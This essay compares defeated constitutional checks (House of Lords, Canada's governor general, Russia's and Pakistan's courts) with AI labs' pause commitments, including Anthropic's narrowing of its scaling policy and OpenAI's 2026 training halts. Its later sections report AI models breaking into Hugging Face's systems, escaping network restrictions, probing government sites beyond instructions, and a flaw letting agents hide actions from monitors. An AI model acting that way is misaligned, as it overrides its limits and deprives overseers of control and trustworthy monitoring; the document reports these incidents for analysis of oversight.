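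Congress could replace the arrangement with a statute, as both Conner and Anthropic want. Members have introduced two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Until a statute passes, the most likely way for Commerce to lose the power is a court ruling that using a model is not an export. The companies with the strongest grounds to seek that ruling will soon want the government's goodwill for their next release.

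## Constitutional checks that were defeated, and what followed

The AI cases are too recent to show how a defeat affects an oversight power over decades, so this section uses constitutional cases in which somebody used the power against open resistance, the outcome was clear, and at least fifteen years have passed. The defeats come from Britain, Canada, the United States, Russia and Pakistan. The European Parliament is included as a contrast because its first serious attempt to use such a power succeeded. These criteria favour famous crises, a selection bias that affects most histories of oversight.

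### The House of Lords and the 1909 budget

In 1909 Britain's unelected House of Lords could reject any bill, although by convention it left taxes and spending to the elected House of Commons. The Liberal government's "People's Budget" proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for welfare. On 30 November the Lords rejected it by 350 votes to 75, according to the Liberal Democrat History Group. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said this breached the constitution and called a general election over the dispute.

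The Liberals stayed in office after the election of January 1910, and the Lords let the budget through that April. The government then tried to end the Lords' veto. It needed the king to threaten to appoint enough Liberal peers to outvote the rest. Barnett notes that Edward VII refused to create any until the electorate had approved the budget. His successor, George V, agreed to create them if the Liberals won a second election, which they did in December. In August 1911 the Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up their veto, as UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* records.

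After the Parliament Act 1911, the Lords could delay a money bill for only a month and most other bills for about two years, until the Commons had passed them in three successive sessions. In 1949 a Labour government reduced this to two sessions. According to the Hansard Society, this was the only substantive change in that year's Act. Peers had rejected it twice in 1948, UK Parliament notes, so the government used the 1911 Act to pass it without them.

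For decades peers used their remaining power cautiously. Under the Salisbury Convention, as UK Parliament explains, they do not vote down government bills promised in an election manifesto. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* counts only seven bills, apart from money bills, that became law over the Lords' objection, including the 1949 Act. Peers gave way on three other bills when the Commons sent them back. The threat of an override was usually enough to deter peers, because they gained little by defeating a bill that the government could pass a year later.

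In 1999 another Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers. *A Stronger Second Chamber* (Russell, 2010) argues that this seems to have strengthened the Lords, although many people had expected it to weaken the house because most of those who left were Conservatives. Elsewhere Russell credits the reform with giving the house new confidence and legitimacy. In January 2022 peers defeated the government 14 times in one day over a police bill, the most since the reform, according to PoliticsHome. Ministers had provoked them by adding new criminal offences after the Commons had passed the bill, so the number of defeats depends partly on what governments attempt.

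The House of Lords never regained its veto over money. It came close to using one in October 2015, when peers voted to delay cuts to tax credits. The government had put the cuts in a regulation instead of a bill, and the Parliament Acts do not cover regulations. The government dropped the cuts but also commissioned a review of the Lords' powers.

The power to delay has proved more useful than it looks. An override now takes at least 13 months, so in a five-year parliament peers can hold back any bill they first receive in roughly the last fifth of the term (13 of 60 months) until after the election. Under the 1911 rules, it was about the last two-fifths (24 of 60 months). An election does not stop the procedure, so a government that wins can still force its bill through, and the delay becomes a veto only if the Commons changes its mind.

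In 2025, MPs voted by a majority of 23 to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death. A group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments, and the bill ran out of time in the Lords (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). An almost identical bill came back to the Commons in September 2026, which could have opened the way to overriding the Lords, but MPs rejected it by 286 to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). About twenty MPs changing sides would account for the shift from a majority of 23 to a defeat by 16.

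The government was neutral on that bill, so the peers who delayed it faced no determined opponent. But peers have also resisted ministers, voting by 219 to 144 in April 2026 to insist on pensions bill amendments that the Commons had rejected (UK Parliament, *Pension Schemes Bill*, 2026). The Lords may find it easier to object because the Commons can lawfully override them, which fits Versteeg's suggestion that a legal override can protect an institution.

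### Canada's governor general in 1926

Canada's governor general, who represents the monarch, can refuse a prime minister's request to dissolve parliament and hold an election. In June 1926 Lord Byng refused such a request from William Lyon Mackenzie King, whose minority government faced a vote of censure over corruption in the customs department. King resigned, and Byng appointed the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen, who was defeated in the Commons by one vote within days. Byng then granted Meighen an election, which King won.

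Nobody abolished the power, but no governor general has refused a Canadian prime minister an election since. The clearest chance to act against a prime minister's wishes came in December 2008, when Stephen Harper asked to suspend parliament for several weeks just before the opposition could vote him out. Governor General Michaëlle Jean considered the request for about two hours and granted it.

Governors general rarely have occasion to refuse an election, because a refusal makes sense only when somebody else can govern, usually soon after an election that gave nobody a majority. The power may therefore seem to have lapsed because of King's victory when there were simply few occasions to use it. Voters in 1926 were also considering tariffs and the customs scandal, so the result was not necessarily a verdict on the refusal.

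A case from British Columbia suggests that the power to refuse an election had not lapsed everywhere. In June 2017 the province's premier, Christy Clark, lost a confidence vote seven weeks after an election and asked for another one. The lieutenant governor, Judith Guichon, the provincial equivalent of the governor general, refused and invited the opposition leader, John Horgan, to take over. Horgan had an agreement with the Green Party and governed for more than three years before calling an election. Both Byng and Guichon had the legal authority to refuse, but Guichon had a replacement premier who could hold a majority. OpenAI's board had no replacement chief executive with comparable support in 2023.

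### Impeachment after Andrew Johnson

The US House of Representatives can impeach a president by a simple majority, which sends him to trial in the Senate. Removing him takes two-thirds of the senators present. In February 1868 the House impeached Andrew Johnson, mainly because he had tried to dismiss his secretary of war in defiance of a law that required the Senate's consent. In May 35 senators voted to convict and 19 to acquit, which left the Senate one vote short of removing him.

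Congress's attempt to remove Andrew Johnson in 1868 failed in Congress itself, so strictly speaking nobody reversed it. Congress kept the power to impeach but did not impeach another president until Bill Clinton in December 1998, 130 years later.

The long gap between presidential impeachments is weaker evidence than it seems that the power had lapsed. The House impeached nine federal judges and a former secretary of war in between, and the Senate removed five of the judges, so the procedure still worked. In 1974 a House committee approved three articles of impeachment against Richard Nixon, who resigned before the full House could vote. The threat of impeachment was still credible enough to end a presidency, though no Congress had impeached a president for 106 years. Johnson's acquittal may have discouraged earlier attempts, but few presidents in that period faced both a strong case for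 impeachment and a hostile majority in Congress.

Later failed impeachments have discouraged Congress even less. The Senate acquitted Clinton in 1999, and the House impeached Donald Trump in 2019 and again in 2021, less than a year after his first acquittal. A House majority can please its own voters even if the Senate acquits, so a failed impeachment may do it very little harm.

### Russia's Constitutional Court after 1993

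Russia created its Constitutional Court in 1991 with wide powers and judges who could serve until age 65. In an early case, the court ruled that President Boris Yeltsin could not merge the police and the security service by decree, and he accepted the ruling after some coaxing. Tatarstan, a region seeking sovereignty, then ignored one of the court's rulings. *The Role of Constitutional Courts* (Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight, 2001) traces how the court's difficulties grew.

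On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and instructed the judges of the Constitutional Court not to meet. The chair, Valery Zorkin, called them together that same day. After three hours he announced that they had ruled, with four judges dissenting, that the decree was grounds for removing Yeltsin from office. Yeltsin won the violent standoff with parliament that followed. His chief of staff warned Zorkin that he might face criminal charges unless he resigned as chair, and Zorkin resigned. The next day, 7 October, Yeltsin suspended the court.

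The judges held their first session under the new constitution in March 1995. New judges served 12 years instead of for life, and the bench had grown from 15 seats to 19. The court could no longer open cases on its own initiative or decide whether political parties were constitutional, but citizens could file complaints more easily.

The court's choice of cases changed sharply. In 1992–93 it decided 29 cases, including nine on the division of power between president and parliament and 11 on individual rights. In 1995–96 it decided 34, including four on the division of power and 24 on rights. Division-of-power cases, the kind most likely to anger a president or parliament, fell from 31% to 12% of the total.

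Epstein and colleagues explain this with a model in which each of the other branches tolerates rulings within a certain distance of what it wants. In an example with invented numbers, rulings fall on a scale from 0 to 10. On the president's power, the president might tolerate only rulings from 8 to 10 and parliament only those from 0 to 2. Every possible ruling would then provoke at least one of them, and a court that wants to survive should turn the case away. On individual rights, the president might tolerate anything from 2 to 7 and parliament anything from 4 to 9, so the court can safely choose any point from 4 to 7. The model also predicts that rulings both sides can accept will make them more tolerant in future, while repeated rulings outside that range will make them less tolerant.

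A new court should therefore build up goodwill with safe cases before it takes on dangerous ones. Russia's first court failed to do this, and the second seems to have learned from it how damaging a defeat could be. The second court refused a case about election rules shortly before the 1995 vote, and one judge explained that it "should not be itching for a political fight".

The change in membership and rules is a competing explanation. Epstein and colleagues place the new judges closer to Yeltsin than the old ones were, and the 1993 constitution had settled many of the disputes between president and parliament, mostly in his favour. A shortage of cases is a less plausible explanation, since the court received tens of thousands of petitions in each period. But they did not sort those petitions by subject, so they could not show how many dangerous cases the judges had turned away. They also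 estimated each side's tolerance from speeches, interviews and press reports when they already knew how the conflict had ended.

Compliance with the court's rulings improved as the court grew more careful. In 1998 Yeltsin said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked because the court had decided and nothing more could be done. That year the court also ruled that he could not run for a third term, which was less risky because he had already said he would not. On the war in Chechnya, which mattered far more to him, the judges avoided some of the issues and mostly ruled in his favour.

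Over the following decades, Russia's court did not follow the model, under which a cautious court should eventually earn enough goodwill to take on harder cases. Zorkin became chair again in 2003 and still held the post in March 2020, when the court approved constitutional changes that let President Vladimir Putin run for two more terms. The same package cut the court to 11 judges. Caution had helped preserve the court, but Putin's growing control over the rest of the state left it little chance to use the authority it had kept.

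### Pakistan's chief justice and the lawyers' movement

Pakistan's Supreme Court could strike down government actions and open cases on its own initiative. Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry used these powers to block the sale of the state steel company in 2006 and to press the security agencies about people who had disappeared. In March 2007 President Pervez Musharraf, who also commanded the army, suspended him. Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched in his support, and in July the other judges restored him.

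Musharraf tried again that November, when the court was about to rule on whether he could serve another term. He declared an emergency and removed about sixty senior judges who refused to take a new oath, including Chaudhry. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, but the elected government that followed delayed reinstating Chaudhry. It gave in on 16 March 2009, as lawyers and opposition supporters marched on the capital.

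The restored court was bolder than before. In July 2009 it declared Musharraf's emergency unconstitutional, and in December it struck down an amnesty that had protected the new president, Asif Ali Zardari, from corruption charges. In 2012 it convicted the prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani, of contempt for refusing to ask Switzerland to reopen a case against Zardari, and removed him from office. Gilani had announced Chaudhry's return on television three years earlier. In 2017, after Chaudhry had retired, the court disqualified another prime minister, Nawaz Sharif.

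The marches probably explain much of this. Each group of supporters had seen the others turn out, which a defeated overseer needs, according to Weingast, and politicians had seen it too. But Chaudhry was an assertive judge before his removal, and the civilian governments he confronted were weaker than Musharraf's in 2007. He might have challenged them even without the lawyers' movement.

Parliament later weakened the court. In October 2024 it gave a committee of its own members the power to choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. In November 2025 it moved the court's constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court, and two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. The governing parties had newer grievances, including a 2024 ruling in favour of their rival Imran Khan's party, so the changes were not simply a delayed response to Chaudhry. But the court had also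 removed two prime ministers, which gave politicians in several parties a reason to want it weaker.

### A first success: the European Parliament

The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission, the EU's executive, but only as a whole and only with two-thirds of the votes cast. In January 1999, members angry about fraud and favouritism tried and lost by 293 votes to 232. But as part of the bargaining, Parliament obtained an inquiry by independent experts. Their report in March was so damaging that the Commission, led by Jacques Santer, resigned the same night, before members could vote again.

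Parliament used a related power in 2004. It must approve a new Commission, again as a whole, so members can block one nominee only by threatening to reject them all. They objected to Rocco Buttiglione, Italy's nominee for the justice post, after he described homosexuality as a sin and made remarks about the role of women. The incoming Commission president, José Manuel Barroso, at first stood by him. On 27 October, facing defeat, Barroso withdrew his whole team. He later proposed a new one with a different Italian nominee.

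Rejecting European Commission nominees then became a normal part of the process. A Bulgarian nominee withdrew under pressure in 2010, and members of the European Parliament rejected a Slovenian nominee in 2014 and nominees from France, Hungary and Romania in 2019. In 2024 they approved every nominee after a deal between the main party groups.

Later Commission presidents could see what had happened to Barroso, and giving up one nominee does much less damage than losing a vote on the whole team. That difference may explain the record just as well as the early victory does. Parliament was also gaining power under the EU's treaties throughout this period, so it would probably have become more assertive anyway. Members have used their power to dismiss a sitting Commission much less effectively, and had passed no motion of censure by the end of 2025.

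### The pattern and its exceptions

| Overseer and power | Contested use | Immediate outcome | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords: veto over bills | Rejected the 1909 budget | Lost the veto in 1911, kept a power to delay | Cautious until 1999, bolder since |
| Canada's governor general: refusing an election | Refused King in 1926 | King won the next election; the power stayed in law | No federal refusal since; one in a province in 2017 |
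| US Congress: removing a president | Impeached Johnson in 1868 | The Senate acquitted him by one vote | Nixon resigned in 1974; impeachments in 1998, 2019 and 2021 |
| Russia's Constitutional Court: ruling against the president | Declared Yeltsin's decree grounds for removal in 1993 | Yeltsin suspended the court until a new constitution | Fewer cases about presidential power after 1995 |
| Pakistan's Supreme Court: ruling against the government | Challenged Musharraf in 2006–07 | He removed the chief justice, who returned in 2009 | Removed prime ministers in 2012 and 2017; lost its constitutional cases in 2025 |
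| European Parliament: dismissing or rejecting the Commission | Pressed Santer in 1999 and Barroso in 2004 | Santer resigned; Barroso replaced his nominee | Stopped nominees in 2010, 2014 and 2019 |

After their defeats, the overseers in Britain, Canada and Russia avoided using their powers in the same way again. The European Parliament, which had succeeded, repeated what had worked. Pakistan is the clearest exception to this pattern. The United States is also an exception, at least since 1999, because the House has impeached again despite acquittals.

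Public support accounts for some of the difference. Pakistan's lawyers held mass street protests in support of their chief justice. In a survey of January 1993, only 10% of Russians said they generally trusted the Constitutional Court, against 23% for the president. Voters returned King in Canada and kept the Liberals in office in Britain. If so, the defeat itself matters less than whether anyone comes to the overseer's defence. Johnson's case doesn't fit this explanation, because voters elected his opponents' candidate president six months after his acquittal.

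An oversight power can apparently fall out of use for a long time without any change to the rules. Canada's governor general and the US Congress kept their formal powers but left them unused for generations. A power that remains in law can also be used again quickly. Guichon needed only a workable alternative government, and the House committee in 1974 needed only a strong case against Nixon. The Lords, by contrast, would need a new Act of Parliament to recover their veto over money bills.

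Time and turnover can also weaken an overseer that nobody has defeated. Hungary's first constitutional court was famously bold in the 1990s. Pinnell reports that once most of the original judges' terms had ended, the court was much less inclined to rule against the state. This change came long before the government enlarged the court after 2010. If the court had lost a confrontation just before those terms ended, observers could easily have blamed the decline on the defeat.

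### Attacks on the US Supreme Court

Six cases are too few to show how much a typical attack changes an overseer's behaviour. In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, Clark (2009) identified every bill introduced in Congress between 1877 and 2006 that would have limited the power of the courts. He compared the number in each year with the number of federal laws the Supreme Court struck down the next year, allowing for party differences between Congress and the court and for lasting differences between groups of justices.

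The court struck down fewer laws after years in which members of Congress introduced many bills to restrict it. It struck down 284 laws over the whole period, and Clark's model predicts that it would have struck down another 143, about half as many again, if Congress had introduced no such bills. In most of these years, members had only proposed restrictions, and the court was not recovering from a defeat.

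Few of the bills had any prospect of passing, and many never received a committee hearing. Clark therefore doubts that the justices feared the bills themselves. After interviewing three justices and ten former law clerks, he concluded that the court treats such bills as evidence of public opinion. Politicians gain votes by attacking an unpopular court and risk losing them by attacking a popular one, so frequent attacks suggest that the public is turning against the justices. The justices hold back because they depend on public support to get their rulings obeyed.

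If that is right, attacks from the court's political allies should have more effect than attacks from its opponents, who would attack even a popular court. Clark reports support for this, but it is weak. In his main models, the estimates of how party control changes the bills' effect are in the opposite direction, and they are too imprecise to settle the question. He also expected the bills to matter more when the court already doubted its standing with the public. The evidence for this is somewhat better, though it covers only fifty years. The bills had no clear effect when the court had reason to feel popular, and their effect grew as its standing fell.

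A shift in public opinion could also produce both the bills and the court's restraint, without either influencing the other. Clark's main result held when he added polling data about the court, but he had such data for only 32 years. He counted the laws the court struck down, rather than the share of challenged laws it struck down, because a nervous court may avoid a constitutional question instead of upholding a law it dislikes. The result was similar when he used the share.

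Later studies have mostly built on Clark's explanation. *Judicial Guardians* (2023) argues that justices dismiss the occasional bill as a gesture to voters but take a growing number as a warning about their legitimacy. Simply counting bills gives a proposal to abolish a court's jurisdiction the same weight as a minor one. Catalano (2025) has developed alternative measures for American state courts that account for which level of court a bill targets. State bills of this kind also very rarely become law, according to Illinois State University.

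Pacific Standard's *Who Would Win a Battle Between a Liberal Congress and a Conservative Supreme Court?* reports that Alyx Mark and Michael Zilis found two justices particularly sensitive to these bills: the chief justice, whose name is attached to the court's reputation, and the swing justice, whose vote tends to decide contentious cases. On a closely divided court, Congress may be able to change the result by worrying just one of them.

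## Pause commitments withdrawn and pauses carried out

The House of Lords and Russia's Constitutional Court lost power after they used it and were defeated. By contrast, Anthropic never paused under the best-known promise to pause AI development, which it made in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training and both times restarted at least part of the work within weeks.

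### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic had to have each level's safeguards in place before it trained or released a model at that level. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive on its own. If Anthropic became able to build more powerful models before it could provide the safeguards for them, it would stop training them, delay their release, or both.

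Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. A model just below the warning threshold at one test could have at most four times the threshold's effective compute at the next, which left a margin of 1.5 (6/4).

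If the alarm went off and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. What came next depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before it continued.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
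- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights at once and executives would consider deleting them.

The restart rule was unusually detailed, although Anthropic itself would judge whether it had met the condition. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's interest in such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the document. Anthropic's public announcement said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

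The 2023 text also gave Anthropic two ways out of its commitments. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up as part of its governance. Anthropic also said it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

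### Changes before the withdrawal

Anthropic narrowed the promise several times before it withdrew it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records the main steps.

| Version | Date | Change that affects a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold margin; the original self-copying threshold no longer triggered level 3 safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each level's successor in advance |
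| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that level 3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Most of these changes have a defensible technical reason. Anthropic, for example, found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, so it moved to every six months. But each change also made the policy less likely to force a halt, and the company that proposed it was the one that would have had to stop.

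By version 2.2, the promise was no longer unconditional. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

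### Version 3.0 and the clauses on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has one list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do, and another of measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It will publish safety goals and grade itself on them, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case rests largely on the claim that competitors' models are as dangerous or worse, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

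An appendix on competitors still contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could bring about two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

First, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress can end the delay even if Anthropic's model has become no safer.

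Second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and that its own safeguards fall short of theirs. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every competitor. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong safety case, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about companies that keep their best models secret.

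Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic feared this situation when it rewrote the policy, and this is probably when people outside the company would most want somebody to stop.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. The July version goes a little further, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions, but any company is free to stop its own work. A commitment is useful because it lets others object when the company carries on.

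In July Anthropic also clarified when it would count AI as having dramatically accelerated AI research. A steady overall pace of progress will not count, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway progress, and that a steady pace achieved with AI's help may simply continue. Version 3.0 had tied this threshold to the definition of a highly capable model, so the clarification may also postpone the point at which the promises to delay begin to apply.

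### Was the old condition ever met?

Nothing public shows that Anthropic ever had a model that needed safeguards it could not provide. It came closest in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models carried a low risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It activated level 3 safeguards as a precaution and, because they were ready, did not need to pause.

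A second threshold concerned models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Crossing the threshold would probably not have forced a halt, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic would mainly have had to write a case about the risks of misaligned models, and it was already publishing a report of that kind.

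Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determinations. Anthropic's 2024 review found that the company had run one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these problems had created no more than minimal risk, which is easy to believe for the models of 2024.

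In May 2025, the month it had to meet its level 3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to a model's weights. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. One of the staff responsible for the policy has since said that stopping these insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the standard had clearly required this, Anthropic might have had to pause in 2025 or find a temporary substitute. The documents never specified exactly which insiders the standard covered, so nobody can say whether a stricter reading would have triggered the promise to pause.

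### Anthropic's reasons

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers could set the pace, and the one that paused could lose its ability to do safety research.

This claim is stronger than it may seem, because one developer's pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody follows. If four developers each independently impose a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). If one of them stops, it falls to 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). To cancel that benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other three to about 6.6%, or by roughly a third. That could happen if they hurried to take advantage of the pause, or if the absent company's safety research had been protecting everyone. Anthropic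 wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It offers no estimate of how much a pause would raise the other developers' risk, and the whole argument depends on the size of that increase.

Anthropic (2026) blamed three problems in combination when it announced the new version. One was that the science of thresholds was too weak. Anthropic had expected a model to cross a danger threshold clearly, which would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

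The other two problems were a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company would find very hard to build alone. RAND, an American research institute, has described a level of security that would protect a model's weights from the most capable states, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining its higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It deserves some credit for rejecting this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

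Supporters of the change inside the company also argued that when a finding of danger obliges a company to stop work, its assessors are under pressure not to find any. Removing that obligation might make the assessment more honest, but it might also make it less important, because a report that a model is dangerous no longer requires anyone to stop.

### The dispute over whether it was binding

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. Some recalled employees telling them repeatedly that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that they should hold Anthropic to it. Others thought that people had relied on the promise to stop when choosing jobs. The critics thought everyone had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to remove that promise.

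Defenders answered that the policy had always allowed amendments and that escape clauses had been part of the idea from the beginning. They saw the policy as a way to make the company work urgently on safeguards and to give legislators a model, and had never counted on a voluntary halt. They also argued that Anthropic could not easily change its commitments, since the revision took about a year of internal effort. Some accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

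The private conversations are hard to verify, and one defender was surprised at how few specific examples critics had produced. But the public documents are enough to support the critics' case. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "commit to pause", and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the first version in the same way. Readers of the emergency clause would have expected Anthropic to abandon the promise only in something like a global crisis. The documents also openly included a power to amend, so Anthropic had the formal authority to do what it did, although its critics had good reason to think it wouldn't.

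### Giving up a power before anyone tests it

The other overseers in this history lost their power to somebody else. Mugabe attacked an unwilling tribunal, and Asquith needed the king's help to overcome the peers. Anthropic had no opponent to overcome when it replaced its pause commitment. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The people the commitment would have restrained wrote its replacement with the agreement of those who might have enforced it.

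A company that expects to break a promise to pause has good reason to withdraw it early. Suppose the damage to its reputation is 3 if it withdraws in a quiet month and 10 if it breaks the promise in a crisis. It should then withdraw early if it thinks the chance of breaking the promise is above 30%. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels. Supporters of the change thought that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies.

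Withdrawing a pause commitment early avoids an open breach, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the promise would have worked. In the model of the new overseer, a single success could restore confidence after a bad start, but here the promise was never tested. Competitors saw only that the company most closely associated with the promise doubted that it could or should keep it. That is some evidence about whether the promise would have held, but much weaker evidence than an actual refusal to pause.

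It is also harder to rally people against withdrawing a commitment before it is needed. Pakistan's lawyers marched because a general had removed a particular judge. When Anthropic changed its policy, no decision about a dangerous model was pending, so objectors could defend only a hypothetical pause. If such a model does appear, Anthropic's employees can still ask for a pause, but they can no longer cite the company's written promise to carry one out.

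A promise that nobody expects Anthropic to keep has drawbacks, and being honest about that has some value. Regulators who believed the 2023 promise might have seen less need for a law. By withdrawing it, Anthropic told them that voluntary restraint had limits.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had halted part of its training for two reasons. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, and the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework, which calls for stricter security.

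Early reports differed on how much training OpenAI had stopped. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as partial. According to the most detailed account, Liu's Chinese-language article *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to watch how the models behaved and to check its safeguards.

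The public therefore learned of the halt when part of it was already over. Altman explained it on the company's behalf, saying that OpenAI would act whenever its models' abilities were outpacing its safety work. Before restarting, OpenAI had to complete its security improvements and have testers attack them. It also introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this demand would continue after the pause.

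Liu reports that some readers doubted the explanation. They asked what evidence would let an outsider check that OpenAI had met its condition. One suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for any training run that was going badly. OpenAI promised a technical report, but from outside, a halt for safety looks much like a halt because training is going badly.

The pause also did not stop the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman had said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the halt would affect later releases. Demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That week, citing Bloomberg, Siddiqui also reported that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated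 with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, but agreement with competitors looked difficult.

### The second pause

On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used a public chatbot on the internet. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but still halted training and testing of its newest models, and any other use in which they could operate software tools. ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to developers kept running.

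OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates the decision to the same day. The pause lasted six days if that date is right, or eleven if OpenAI stopped as soon as it discovered the incident.

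OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. This is a weak restart rule because it doesn't specify the safeguards or a test they must pass, and OpenAI alone judges whether it is confident. OpenAI was firmer about the training run that had produced the incident, which it decided not to restart. It would begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on task.

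Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI tightened its security, cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. This test was serious and went beyond what the restart rule required. But OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought its most advanced training was still paused.

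The day before that disclosure, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. The review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in such systems when a company lets them look, but it took place earlier in the year, so it doesn't establish that the October restart was premature. Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked outsiders to approve the restart.

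### A shelved model and a debate among staff

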